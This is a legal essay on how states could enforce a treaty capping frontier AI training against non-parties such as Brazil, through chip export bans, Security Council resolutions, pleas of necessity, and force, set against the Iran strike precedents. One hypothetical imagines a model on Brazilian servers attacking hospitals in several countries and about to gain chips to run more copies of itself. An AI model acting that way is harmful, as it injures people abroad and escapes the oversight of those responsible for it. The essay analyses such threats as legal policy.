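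A short-lived American rule came closer to a legal ranking of states. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration divided countries into three groups for buying advanced chips. Eighteen allies and partners could buy them almost freely, while China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rest, including Brazil, India and Poland, had a default cap of about 50,000 chips each through 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. The United States had been able to set the caps without asking the states affected because it controlled the supply.

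### Where trade law gets in the way

General international law does not oblige the United States to let Nvidia sell chips to Brazil, but the World Trade Organization's rules may. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids members to restrict exports to one another by bans, quotas or licences, and Article I forbids them to favour one member over another. A promise in an AI treaty that Brazil had not joined would not excuse a breach of either article. Under Article 30 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, when one state is a party to two treaties and another to only one of them, the treaty they share governs their relations, and for Brazil and the United States that would be the GATT.

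Governments that restrict exports rely on the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT, which permits action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in three situations:

- the action relates to nuclear material;
- it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods meant directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment;
- the member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

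The United States has long maintained that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and claimed that no panel could review its reasons. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, meaning armed conflict or serious tension or instability. A state's choice of measure needed only to be made in good faith and be plausibly connected to its security. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were clearly an emergency. In 2022 other panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs because a worldwide surplus of metal was not comparable in gravity to war.

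China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States answered that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security, and the case appears not to have gone beyond consultations. If a panel heard it, the emergency argument might not succeed. The two countries are rivals, but they opened a standing dialogue on AI in 2026, and the United States licenses some of the sales it calls dangerous. The United States would have a stronger argument about military supply, since the Chinese armed forces could use the same chips. That argument would be weaker for a blanket ban on sales to Brazil, where most buyers would be civilian.

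A treaty that denied chips to every non-party might do better under Article XX(b) of the GATT, which permits measures necessary to protect human life but not arbitrary discrimination between countries in the same position. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that an American ban on shrimp imports failed this condition, partly because it required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme for protecting sea turtles as the United States. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that let countries protect turtles by other, comparably effective means. On that reasoning, a chip ban based on how well a country regulates AI would be easier to defend than one based on whether it has signed the treaty. If Brazil had not signed but supervised its laboratories as strictly as Germany, refusing to sell chips to Brazil while selling them to Germany would look arbitrary.

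Winning a WTO case might not help Brazil much. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing state can stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, as the United States did over steel.

In addition to withholding chips, parties might ban imports of AI services from non-parties and adopt rules against assisting banned research that apply to people and firms even when they are abroad, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes. A ban on imported services raises much the same questions under the WTO's services agreement. A government may generally forbid its own citizens to do banned research anywhere, so the United States could prosecute an American engineer who moved to São Paulo to do it. It would have no obvious right to prosecute a Brazilian for research done in Brazil that Brazilian law allowed. The team also proposes cyber operations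 and the seizure of hardware, which would breach duties owed to Brazil and would need a separate legal excuse.

### Legislation by the Security Council

Unlike a group of sellers, the Security Council can order a state to stop. Article 39 of the UN Charter lets it determine that a threat to the peace exists and decide on measures, which Article 25 obliges members to carry out. Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to hand over two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, but Libya claimed the right under another treaty to try them itself. The International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to five, to protect that claimed right while the case was pending, because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty.

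Until 2001 the Council mostly used these powers in particular crises. But in September 2001 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, without naming a country or setting an end date. Several of these duties came from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified at the time of the September 11 attacks. The resolution therefore bound states that had not joined the convention to some of its main obligations.

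Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorists, and to control exports of related materials. India said during the debate that it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. The resolution partly met this concern by declaring that it did not alter rights and obligations under the NPT or the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

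Critics say the Council was acting as a world legislature. They hold that Article 39 concerns actual threats, not general rules for the future, and that the Charter's drafters never meant fifteen governments to write law for all the others. The German jurist Stefan Talmon argued in 2005 that the Council could legislate if its rules were necessary and proportionate and reflected the general will of UN members. The text supports his view, since Article 39 does not require the threat to come from a named state. Later practice does too, because governments reported to the Council on how they were carrying out both resolutions. But states consented to this power in 1945, or when they joined the UN, without being able to foresee its uses, and most had no vote when it was used. Resolution 1540 is therefore compatible with Kelsen's idea of equality, but not with states having an equal part in making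 law.

### The orders to Iran

The Council has also taken away a freedom that the NPT leaves to its parties. In July 2006, after inspectors had found undeclared nuclear work in Iran, it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. In December it repeated the demand in resolution 1737 and imposed sanctions. Iran replied that Article IV gave it an inalienable right to enrich. The Council had not made the same demand of Germany, Japan or Brazil, which also had enrichment plants.

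Most of Iran's legal argument fails because, under Article 103, its Charter obligation to carry out the Council's decisions prevailed over whatever Article IV allowed. A better objection was that resolution 1737 invoked Chapter VII without expressly finding a threat to the peace, although the Council's members evidently believed they had the power to act. Council decisions also bind members that vote against them. In June 2010 Brazil, then an elected member, voted against further sanctions on Iran, lost by 12 votes to 2 with 1 abstention, and had to apply them.

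After Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, resolution 2231 ended the Security Council's earlier resolutions but allowed them to return through a mechanism known as "snapback". If any participant in the agreement notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the earlier resolutions would apply again after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because one permanent member could block continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

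France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only 4 of the 9 votes it needed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The three governments treated the old resolutions as back in force from 28 September. Iran, Russia and China said the notice was invalid because the Europeans had broken the agreement themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In their view, resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October.

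The Europeans have the better reading of the resolution, which requires only that a participant give notice of what it "believes" to be significant non-performance. The opposing argument rests on a general principle that a state should not rely on an agreement it has violated, and no court has decided whether that principle limits the clause. Governments disagree about whether Iran is still under a legal order to stop enriching uranium. Two permanent members of the Security Council regard the order as expired and are unlikely to enforce it.

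### An order to stop training AI

The Security Council could probably find that frontier AI threatens the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, and in 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to the peace, though that resolution imposed no binding duties. The finding would be easy to justify for a model that had attacked power grids in several countries, and harder but possible for a laboratory training a similar model without controls. A finding that all training above 10²⁴ FLOP is a threat would depend on disputed forecasts and would condemn work that companies in the United States and China do openly.

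Politics would be a greater obstacle than the wording of Article 39. In 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution to treat climate change as a security risk in the Council's work. In December 2025, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 167 states voted for informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI, but the United States and Russia were among the five against. A separate demand for human control over nuclear command systems passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, four of the Council's five permanent members, voted against it. Governments that oppose non-binding texts on narrow military uses are unlikely to support a binding limit on commercial training.

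If they changed their minds, the Council might copy resolution 1540 and order every state to prevent private companies from training above the ceiling. That would cover most frontier developers, but a government could avoid the rule by nationalizing a project. The Council could close this gap by including state projects. The five permanent members would then formally have the same duty as Brazil, but each could veto a finding that it had broken the rule, or any sanctions against it.

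The permanent members would also be the wrong privileged group for the hypothetical agreement. The United States and China could not use the Council unless Russia, France and the United Kingdom at least acquiesced, and could never use it against those three. The Council could bind Canada, South Korea, Israel and Brazil against their will. A resolution that openly exempted the permanent members would be open to challenge, because Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the Charter's principles, the first of which is sovereign equality. But no court has a general power to review the Council's decisions, so the excluded states could hope for little more than an advisory opinion.

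Elected members would have more influence before the vote, when seven of them together could refuse to support the ceiling without an expiry date. Without one, the ceiling would remain until the Council repealed it, and any permanent member could veto the repeal. If the ceiling expired after two years, the five permanent members would have to win over elected members again for each renewal.

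## Pleading necessity or precaution

A government that could not persuade the Security Council to act might restrict a non-party on its own authority and argue that the danger left it no choice. International lawyers call this defence necessity. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation, so a state needs it only if it has broken one. The United States, for example, could refuse to sell chips to Brazil without pleading necessity if it had never promised to sell them.

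When Germany invaded Belgium and Luxembourg in August 1914, its chancellor told the Reichstag that "necessity knows no law". The International Law Commission calls this perhaps the classic abuse of the plea of necessity. It drafted the modern rule, Article 25 of its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, in deliberately restrictive terms. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts accept that Article 25 largely reflects customary law.

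A successful plea does not end the obligation or give the pleading state any authority over the other state. According to the International Law Commission, such defences work "as a shield rather than a sword". The United States might escape liability for withholding chips from Brazil, but Brazil would have no duty to stop training AI models. A state that pleads necessity must also prove it, partly because it often knows the facts best.

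### What Article 25 requires

A state must satisfy all of these conditions:

- *Essential interest.* The act protects an essential interest of the state, its people or the international community. There is no fixed list of such interests.
- *Grave and imminent peril.* The state can establish the peril objectively. Fearing that it is possible is not enough.
- *Only way.* No other lawful means would work. A slower or more expensive alternative rules out the plea, and so does cooperation through an international organisation if it would do the job.
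- *No serious harm to another essential interest.* The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state that suffers the breach, or of the international community.
- *No exclusion.* The broken obligation does not itself rule out the plea, as some of the laws of war do.
- *No contribution.* The state did not contribute substantially to the situation.

Under Article 26, no excuse covers the breach of a peremptory norm, so a state cannot plead necessity to justify aggression. Under Article 27, the state must resume complying with its obligation as the peril passes, and it may still have to compensate others for material losses. The Commission provided for compensation because a state could otherwise protect its own interests at an innocent country's expense.

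### A wrecked tanker and an unfinished dam

In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the oil that remained. It offered no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and the lack of alternatives. No state protested, and governments later agreed a convention for such cases. The Commission treats the bombing as an example of necessity. It is a weak precedent because Britain did not plead the defence and no court considered it. But the facts fit Article 25 well, since the oil was already in the sea and Britain had tried other means.

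Hungary's case was much less clear. In May 1989 it suspended work on its part of a Danube dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia, fearing damage to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) is still the leading judgment on necessity. The judges accepted that a state's natural environment can be an essential interest, and that a distant peril can be imminent if the evidence at the time shows that it is "certain and inevitable".

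Hungary failed on the other conditions. The judges found the dangers uncertain and thought Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the river water or adding gravel to the riverbed. The two governments were also still negotiating. Hungary had itself helped bring the situation about. It had asked to slow the work in 1983, asked to speed it up in early 1989, and suspended it three months later.

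Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, asks why the Court did not apply the precautionary principle, which seems suited to uncertain environmental damage. One explanation is that necessity requires more proof. Precaution supports action before the science is settled, whereas Article 25 requires a state to establish the peril before it breaches an international obligation. The Commission allows some uncertainty about the future, provided the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

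### Opposite verdicts on Argentina's crisis

In the 1990s Argentina let foreign investors in its gas industry set their charges in US dollars. When its economy collapsed at the end of 2001, it converted the charges into pesos and froze them. The peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, brought claims under the same investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity in both cases.

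The CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity in 2005. It found that Argentina had other options and that government policies dating from the 1990s had contributed significantly to the crisis. The American Society of International Law gives the award as $133.2 million. In 2006 the LG&E tribunal excused Argentina for the period from December 2001 to April 2003 and made the investor bear its losses from those months. It relied mainly on a treaty clause allowing measures necessary for public order or essential security, and used Article 25 as support.

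The tribunals disagreed about Argentina's own contribution to the crisis. The LG&E tribunal faulted the investors for not proving that Argentina had helped to cause it, although the Commission puts the burden of proof on the state that pleads necessity. The CMS award is more convincing on that point, but ASIL reports that a committee reviewing it found a "manifest error of law" because the tribunal had confused the treaty's clause with the stricter customary defence. IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* explains that the award survived because such committees have no power to correct errors of law.

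*Understanding the Debate over Necessity* (Martinez 2012) counts four awards on the necessity plea in the gas industry. Three went against Argentina, and review committees later annulled two of those. According to the legal news site Mondaq, one committee criticized the arbitrators for adopting an economist's opinion that the government was partly at fault instead of making their own legal findings. Judges in an AI case could make the same mistake if they let computer scientists decide whether a state had contributed to the danger.

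### Countermeasures answer an earlier breach

Necessity can excuse a breach against a state that has done nothing wrong, whereas a countermeasure is a response to another state's breach. For example, in 1978 French police stopped passengers from leaving a Pan Am plane in Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States responded by moving to ban Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators upheld its right to do so.

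A countermeasure is meant to make the responsible state comply and repair the injury. It must be proportionate, temporary and free of force, and may be directed only at that state.

If Brazil had joined the AI treaty and secretly trained a model above the ceiling, the United States could, as a countermeasure, suspend chip sales it had promised to Brazil, without proving any peril. If Brazil had never joined, the same training run would not break the treaty, so the United States would have to show that Brazil had breached some other obligation, most likely its duty under customary law to prevent harm abroad.

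### Precaution and the state that runs the risk

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration provides that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. The idea seems well suited to the uncertainty about frontier AI, but the Declaration is not binding, and Principle 15 gives no state the power to take such measures on another state's territory.

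Courts have mostly applied precaution to the state responsible for the risky activity. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed. It found that a state fails in its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", a finding the International Court of Justice later noted with approval. The chamber also declined to set a lower general standard for developing countries, because companies might then seek out the sponsor with the weakest requirements. AI developers might likewise choose to train models where requirements are weakest.

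In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina complained about a mill that Uruguay had allowed on their shared river. It argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove the mill was safe. The judges accepted that precaution might help them interpret the two countries' river treaty, but refused to reverse the burden of proof. They found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina, but not its duty to prevent pollution. Argentina had no right to veto the mill, and the judges let it keep running.

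The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been stricter still. In 1998 it ruled against a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, holding that precaution did not override the duty to base such a ban on a risk assessment. The WTO's agreement on food safety, animal diseases and plant pests allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, but the government must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. In 2003 the appeals body rejected Japan's attempt to use this rule against American apples, because the plant disease that worried Japan had been studied extensively and remaining uncertainty did not make the evidence insufficient. The agreement does not cover AI chips, but these rulings suggest that a trade panel would require more than a general fear of large models.

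States have occasionally invoked precaution to restrain foreigners. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas because it feared that hunters would wipe out the herd. It called the ban precautionary and offered to negotiate with Britain. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas to protect fish stocks, then released the ship and agreed to repeal the rules as they applied to Spanish vessels. The International Court of Justice had no jurisdiction to decide whether the seizure was lawful. Both cases concerned waters outside any state's territory, whereas a data centre in São Paulo is under Brazil's authority.

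### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Since the 1941 *Trail Smelter* award, on fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States, tribunals have held that a state must not let its territory be used to cause serious environmental damage in another. The International Court of Justice extended this duty to the global climate in its advisory opinion of July 2025. Due diligence requires a state to take the measures reasonably available to it, with precaution guiding how much care is enough. The state must do more as the probability and seriousness of the harm increase, and it must seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk.

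This duty treats states unequally, but in the opposite direction from the two-tier AI agreement, because the judges expect more of states with greater means. If a similar duty applied to AI, the United States and China would have to take stricter precautions than Brazil, and neither could use its technical lead to justify exempting itself.

A state cannot escape the duty by staying out of treaties. The judges advised that a state outside the climate treaties may meet its customary duties by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not cooperate, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply. States do not have to conclude treaties, but they must try in good faith to achieve some form of collective action. By analogy, Brazil could refuse to sign an AI agreement but might have to discuss the risks and supervise its laboratories.

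The analogy is limited because the opinion concerns the environment, and a model that attacks a power grid does a different kind of damage. A claimant could rely instead on the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, which forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights, but the claimant would then have to prove what the government knew. The opinion also sets a strict standard for climate change because the judges considered the risk "indisputably established", which is not true of the worst predictions about AI.

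States owe this duty to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains, so a country might complain of a breach without having suffered any special injury. The Commission left open whether a state that is not individually injured may respond with countermeasures.

### A chip ban on Brazil

Suppose a company in São Paulo announces a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States stops all sales of AI chips to Brazil, which breaks the GATT's rule against export bans. After a WTO panel finds that the GATT's security exception does not apply, the United States pleads necessity.

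Brazil would first object that the GATT has its own exceptions for emergencies and so leaves no room for a plea of necessity. The International Court of Justice raised a similar question in its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory but did not answer it. If the plea is available, the United States can easily show an essential interest, since protecting its population from a pandemic or a widespread cyberattack would qualify.

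The peril is harder to establish. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published the second *International AI Safety Report*. They noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. That is a good reason for safeguards, but Article 25 requires more than a possible danger. The report also described wide disagreement about the risk of losing control of AI. MIRI fears human extinction, while the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would spread through society slowly enough for people to adapt.

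Disagreement among experts does not defeat the plea, but the United States would have to show that this particular run threatened grave harm. The run's size alone would not prove that, since Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about twice as much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Evidence of what similar models had actually done would carry more weight than forecasts, especially if the Brazilian company planned to omit safeguards that others used. President Trump's public opposition to controls on AI would also weaken the American position.

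The ban would probably fail the "only way" condition too. Washington could ask Brazil to inspect the laboratory, or sell the chips on condition that monitors watch how the company uses them. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete the run within four months. A ban on new sales would not stop the company if it already had that many, and if it did not, refusing to sell chips to Brazilian hospitals and banks would go further than necessary. A long ban on all sales might also seriously impair Brazil's essential economic interests, whereas a short delay to one order would not.

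Whether the United States contributed to the peril depends on which peril it pleads. If it pleads a single reckless training run in São Paulo, American companies may have contributed only remotely, by developing the methods and making the chips. The Commission excludes incidental or peripheral contributions. If the peril is the worldwide race to build superhuman AI, the United States has contributed at least as much as any other country, and its government has opposed international limits. A tribunal that followed CMS would count such policies against it. China would have the same difficulty. The Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines but is not a leader in frontier training, would have a better argument, although its exports help others to train.

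A plea of necessity could succeed for a narrower measure. Suppose a model on the company's servers is attacking hospitals in several countries, and Brazil has tried to shut it down and failed. The company is due to receive 5,000 chips the next day, which would let the model run many more copies of itself. If the United States has no other way to keep the chips from the model, it could hold the shipment for two weeks and plead necessity with some confidence, unless the model was a copy of an American one whose developer had failed to secure it.

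Even then, the United States would have to release the chips once the danger had passed, and it might owe compensation for the delay. At the 2025 price, the shipment would be worth about $156 million, and two weeks' interest at 5 per cent a year would be about $300,000.

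## Using force against a forbidden programme

Withholding chips would not stop a company in São Paulo that already had enough of them, and a government that feared the company's model might consider destroying its data centre. The government could not plead necessity to excuse an act of aggression, and unless the Security Council had authorised the attack, it would have to claim self-defence. The closest precedents are five attacks since 1981 on countries that the attackers accused of seeking weapons of mass destruction.

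### When a state may strike first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", both for the victim and for allies that come to its aid. They must report their actions to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Customary law also requires force to be proportionate and necessary, so a state must first try any peaceful means that might work.

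Lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye summarised in June 2025, distinguishes three positions. The strictest requires a state to wait until an attack has occurred. The second also allows it to pre-empt an imminent attack, for example by destroying missiles while enemy crews are fuelling them. The third allows preventive force, such as bombing a missile factory because a hostile government might one day fire the missiles made there. Milanovic writes that most international lawyers consider preventive force legally untenable. The International Court of Justice has left open whether a state may pre-empt an imminent attack.

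Governments that claim a right to pre-empt usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, held that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) uses this test to argue that a state need not suffer an attack before it responds. That is a fair reading, but few weapons programmes would meet the test, because a bomb or missile that is years from completion leaves time for deliberation.

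### Osirak, Iraq and the Syrian reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to operate. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspections covered the reactor. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs and that striking it once it was running would spread radiation over Baghdad.

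The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and recognised Iraq's right to redress. The United States voted in favour but gave mixed reasons. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes an American statement that a state's military capacity to destroy another was not a sufficient basis for force. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council that her country's judgment rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means, which left room for a strike after diplomacy failed.

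The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, claiming that it still had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles. The two governments argued that Iraq had materially breached the ceasefire terms the Security Council set in 1991, and that this revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. President George W. Bush had publicly defended preventive action the year before, but Just Security points out that his government did not make it the legal case for the invasion. The two governments had sought a further resolution and dropped it for lack of support. The Council neither condemned nor approved the invasion. France, Russia and China opposed it, dozens of other states backed it, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan later called it illegal.

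In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. It did not acknowledge the attack until 2018 and made no legal claim at the time. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace but denied having a nuclear programme. The Security Council did nothing, and few governments protested. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor.

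States' silence after the 2007 strike is weak evidence for the view, held by some lawyers, that states had come to tolerate such strikes. Silence can count as acceptance of a new rule only if states know what happened and have reason to react, and in 2007 neither the attacker nor the victim said what the target was.

### The attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, missile bases, commanders and scientists. Sa'ar and Danon (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, gave the Security Council the Israeli government's reasons. They wrote that intelligence had shown Iran speeding up secret work on a nuclear weapon, that the threat was "existential and imminent", and that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop it. They also described the fighting as part of an ongoing armed conflict. Just Security notes that Israel did not expressly invoke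 self-defence or Article 51.

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, on 22 June 2025. Its *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) cited Article 51, claiming collective self-defence of Israel. Its stated objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, which is closer to prevention than to stopping an attack. The Security Council held emergency meetings but adopted no resolution. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned the Israeli operation, while France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

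A ceasefire held from 24 June until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States and Iran had just finished a third round of indirect talks and were preparing for more in Vienna, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) called the war "the latest stage" of an existing conflict and claimed self-defence for both the United States and Israel. Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, also invoked Article 51.

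On 11 March the Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states. Khaleej Times' *UN Security Council passes resolution demanding Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reports that 13 members voted for the resolution, China and Russia abstained, and the text did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting received only four votes, with two against and nine abstentions, according to RTHK's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attack on Gulf* (2026). With so little support for the draft, the United States did not need to use its veto, which would also have let it block any condemnation.

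### Was it one long war?

Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany made the best legal case for Israel's first attack in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025). They accept that preventive self-defence is unlawful but argue that Israel was already under attack. Iranian-backed armed groups had been firing on Israel since October 2023, and Iran itself had launched hundreds of missiles at it in April and October 2024. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a victim may defend itself against a state that is "substantially involved" in an armed group's attacks. If all of this was one conflict, Israel did not need to suffer a new armed attack in June 2025 before escalating. It had to show only that escalating was necessary and proportionate, and evidence that Iran was close to a bomb would help show that.

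The American government later dropped even that condition. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), issued by its legal adviser, maintains that a state in an ongoing conflict has no duty to keep reassessing necessity and proportionality. It argues that a conflict continues until military operations have stopped and the situation is stable enough that fighting is unlikely to resume, and that a pause for failed negotiations does not end it. Israel's Foreign Ministry took much the same position in a paper reprinted in *JUSTICE*.

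The main objection is that this confuses two bodies of law. The rules on how to fight apply whenever an armed conflict exists, and a very small incident can start one. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) cites the Red Cross view that capturing a single soldier may be enough. The rules on when a state may resort to force are separate and much stricter. Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

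The argument also fits the facts of 2026 badly. President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and that October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. Cohen and Shany returned to the question in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) and found the second attack harder to justify, because ceasefires had ended or sharply reduced the fighting on every front and the first attack had set back Iran's nuclear programme. The theory of a single war is therefore arguable for Israel in June 2025, when the Houthis in Yemen were still firing at it, but weak for February 2026. The United States' own claim is even weaker, because its legal adviser identified no Iranian attack on Americans after June 2025.

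### The last window of opportunity

The other argument changes what "imminent" means. A court would ask whether the victim will have another chance to prevent the attack, rather than how soon the attack will come. The State Department's legal adviser argued that self-defence cannot require a state to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because by then it would be too late. He would also weigh the weapon's destructive power, the other government's past conduct and the secrecy of its programme. The problem he describes is real, because a missile can reach Israel from Iran in minutes, and a rule that always required a state to wait for the launch would protect the attacker better than the victim.

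Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) rejects the test both as a description of the law and as a reform. The test removes much of what separates pre-emption from prevention. According to an account in Middle East Eye, imminence requires both clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a narrow period in which to stop it. If hostility and a weapons programme were enough to prove that intention, many rivals could lawfully attack each other.

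A government can also be wrong that it has reached its last opportunity to attack. Israel claimed this in June 2025, but there was another opportunity eight months later. When the second attack began, Omani mediators had brought the United States and Iran back to talks and expected technical discussions the following week. The legal adviser himself did not rely on imminence to justify that attack. In 1981 the Security Council condemned the Osirak strike despite Israel's claim that it would soon be too dangerous to bomb the reactor.

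### Whether practice has changed the law

Repeated violations can lead to a new customary rule only if other states accept the conduct as lawful. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice explained that a state which breaks a rule but justifies its conduct by claiming an exception tends to confirm the rule. The attackers claimed self-defence, Security Council authority or an existing war in four of the five attacks, while Israel gave no justification for the fifth. No attacker openly asserted a general right to destroy another state's programme because it might become dangerous, although Israel came close in 1981.

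Other governments' reactions have become much milder. Canada and Australia supported the 2026 operation within hours. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying it under international law would have "relatively little effect". Belgium's foreign minister accepted that the way it was conducted did not comply with the norms, but called it justified for global security. Cohen and Shany compare this to the "illegal but legitimate" defence of NATO's 1999 bombing over Kosovo. Governments that excuse an operation in these terms acknowledge that it was unlawful. Spain and Italy rejected the 2026 operation's legality, and China, Russia and the African Union condemned it. The prohibition of aggression is also a peremptory norm, which only another norm of the same rank could modify.

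The attacks have therefore breached the law without changing it so far, but the consequences of a breach have changed. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel, whereas in 2026 it condemned only Iran.

### Bombing sites that inspectors were watching

Osirak, Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were all under IAEA safeguards. In resolution 487 the Council called the Osirak attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards system, because a state that opens a site to inspectors expects some security in return. After the June 2025 strikes Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), which considers the strikes unlawful, cites this "verification gap" as one reason it has become more urgent for states to obey the rules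 on using force. In a March 2026 letter, Iran (2026) reported further attacks on Natanz and one that hit a structure 350 metres from its working power reactor at Bushehr.

The attackers answer that Iran had not met its own obligations. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's first strike. That finding gave the Security Council grounds to act, but it did not give any state the right to bomb Iran. Cohen and Shany, who were sympathetic to Israel's case, said that Iran's treaty violations did not affect their view of preventive force.

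The NPT does not prohibit its parties from attacking inspected sites, so a victim has to rely on the UN Charter. India and Pakistan, both outside the treaty, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January.

The omission would matter more in an AI agreement. The MIRI draft's register of large clusters would give other governments the location of each one. If Brazil thought those governments might use its declarations to choose targets, it would have a reason to hide some clusters. An AI treaty should therefore forbid attacks on declared sites and refer suspected violations to the treaty's own body or the Security Council. This would not stop a state determined to attack, but it would remove any argument that the treaty allowed the attack.

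### A data centre as a target

Scher and colleagues include "Disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed" among their means of enforcement, after export controls, sanctions and visa bans. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be able to suppress dangerous development in countries that don't join. Whether such disruption is legal depends on the form it takes.

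If Brazil had not joined the regime and a Brazilian company began a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, bombing the data centre would be unlawful preventive force, because nobody would yet have attacked anyone. The attacker might reply that the last-window argument fits AI better than it fits nuclear weapons. A state can deter a nuclear-armed enemy for decades, but if a superintelligence could wipe out humanity soon after it was built, the only chance to stop it would come before it existed.

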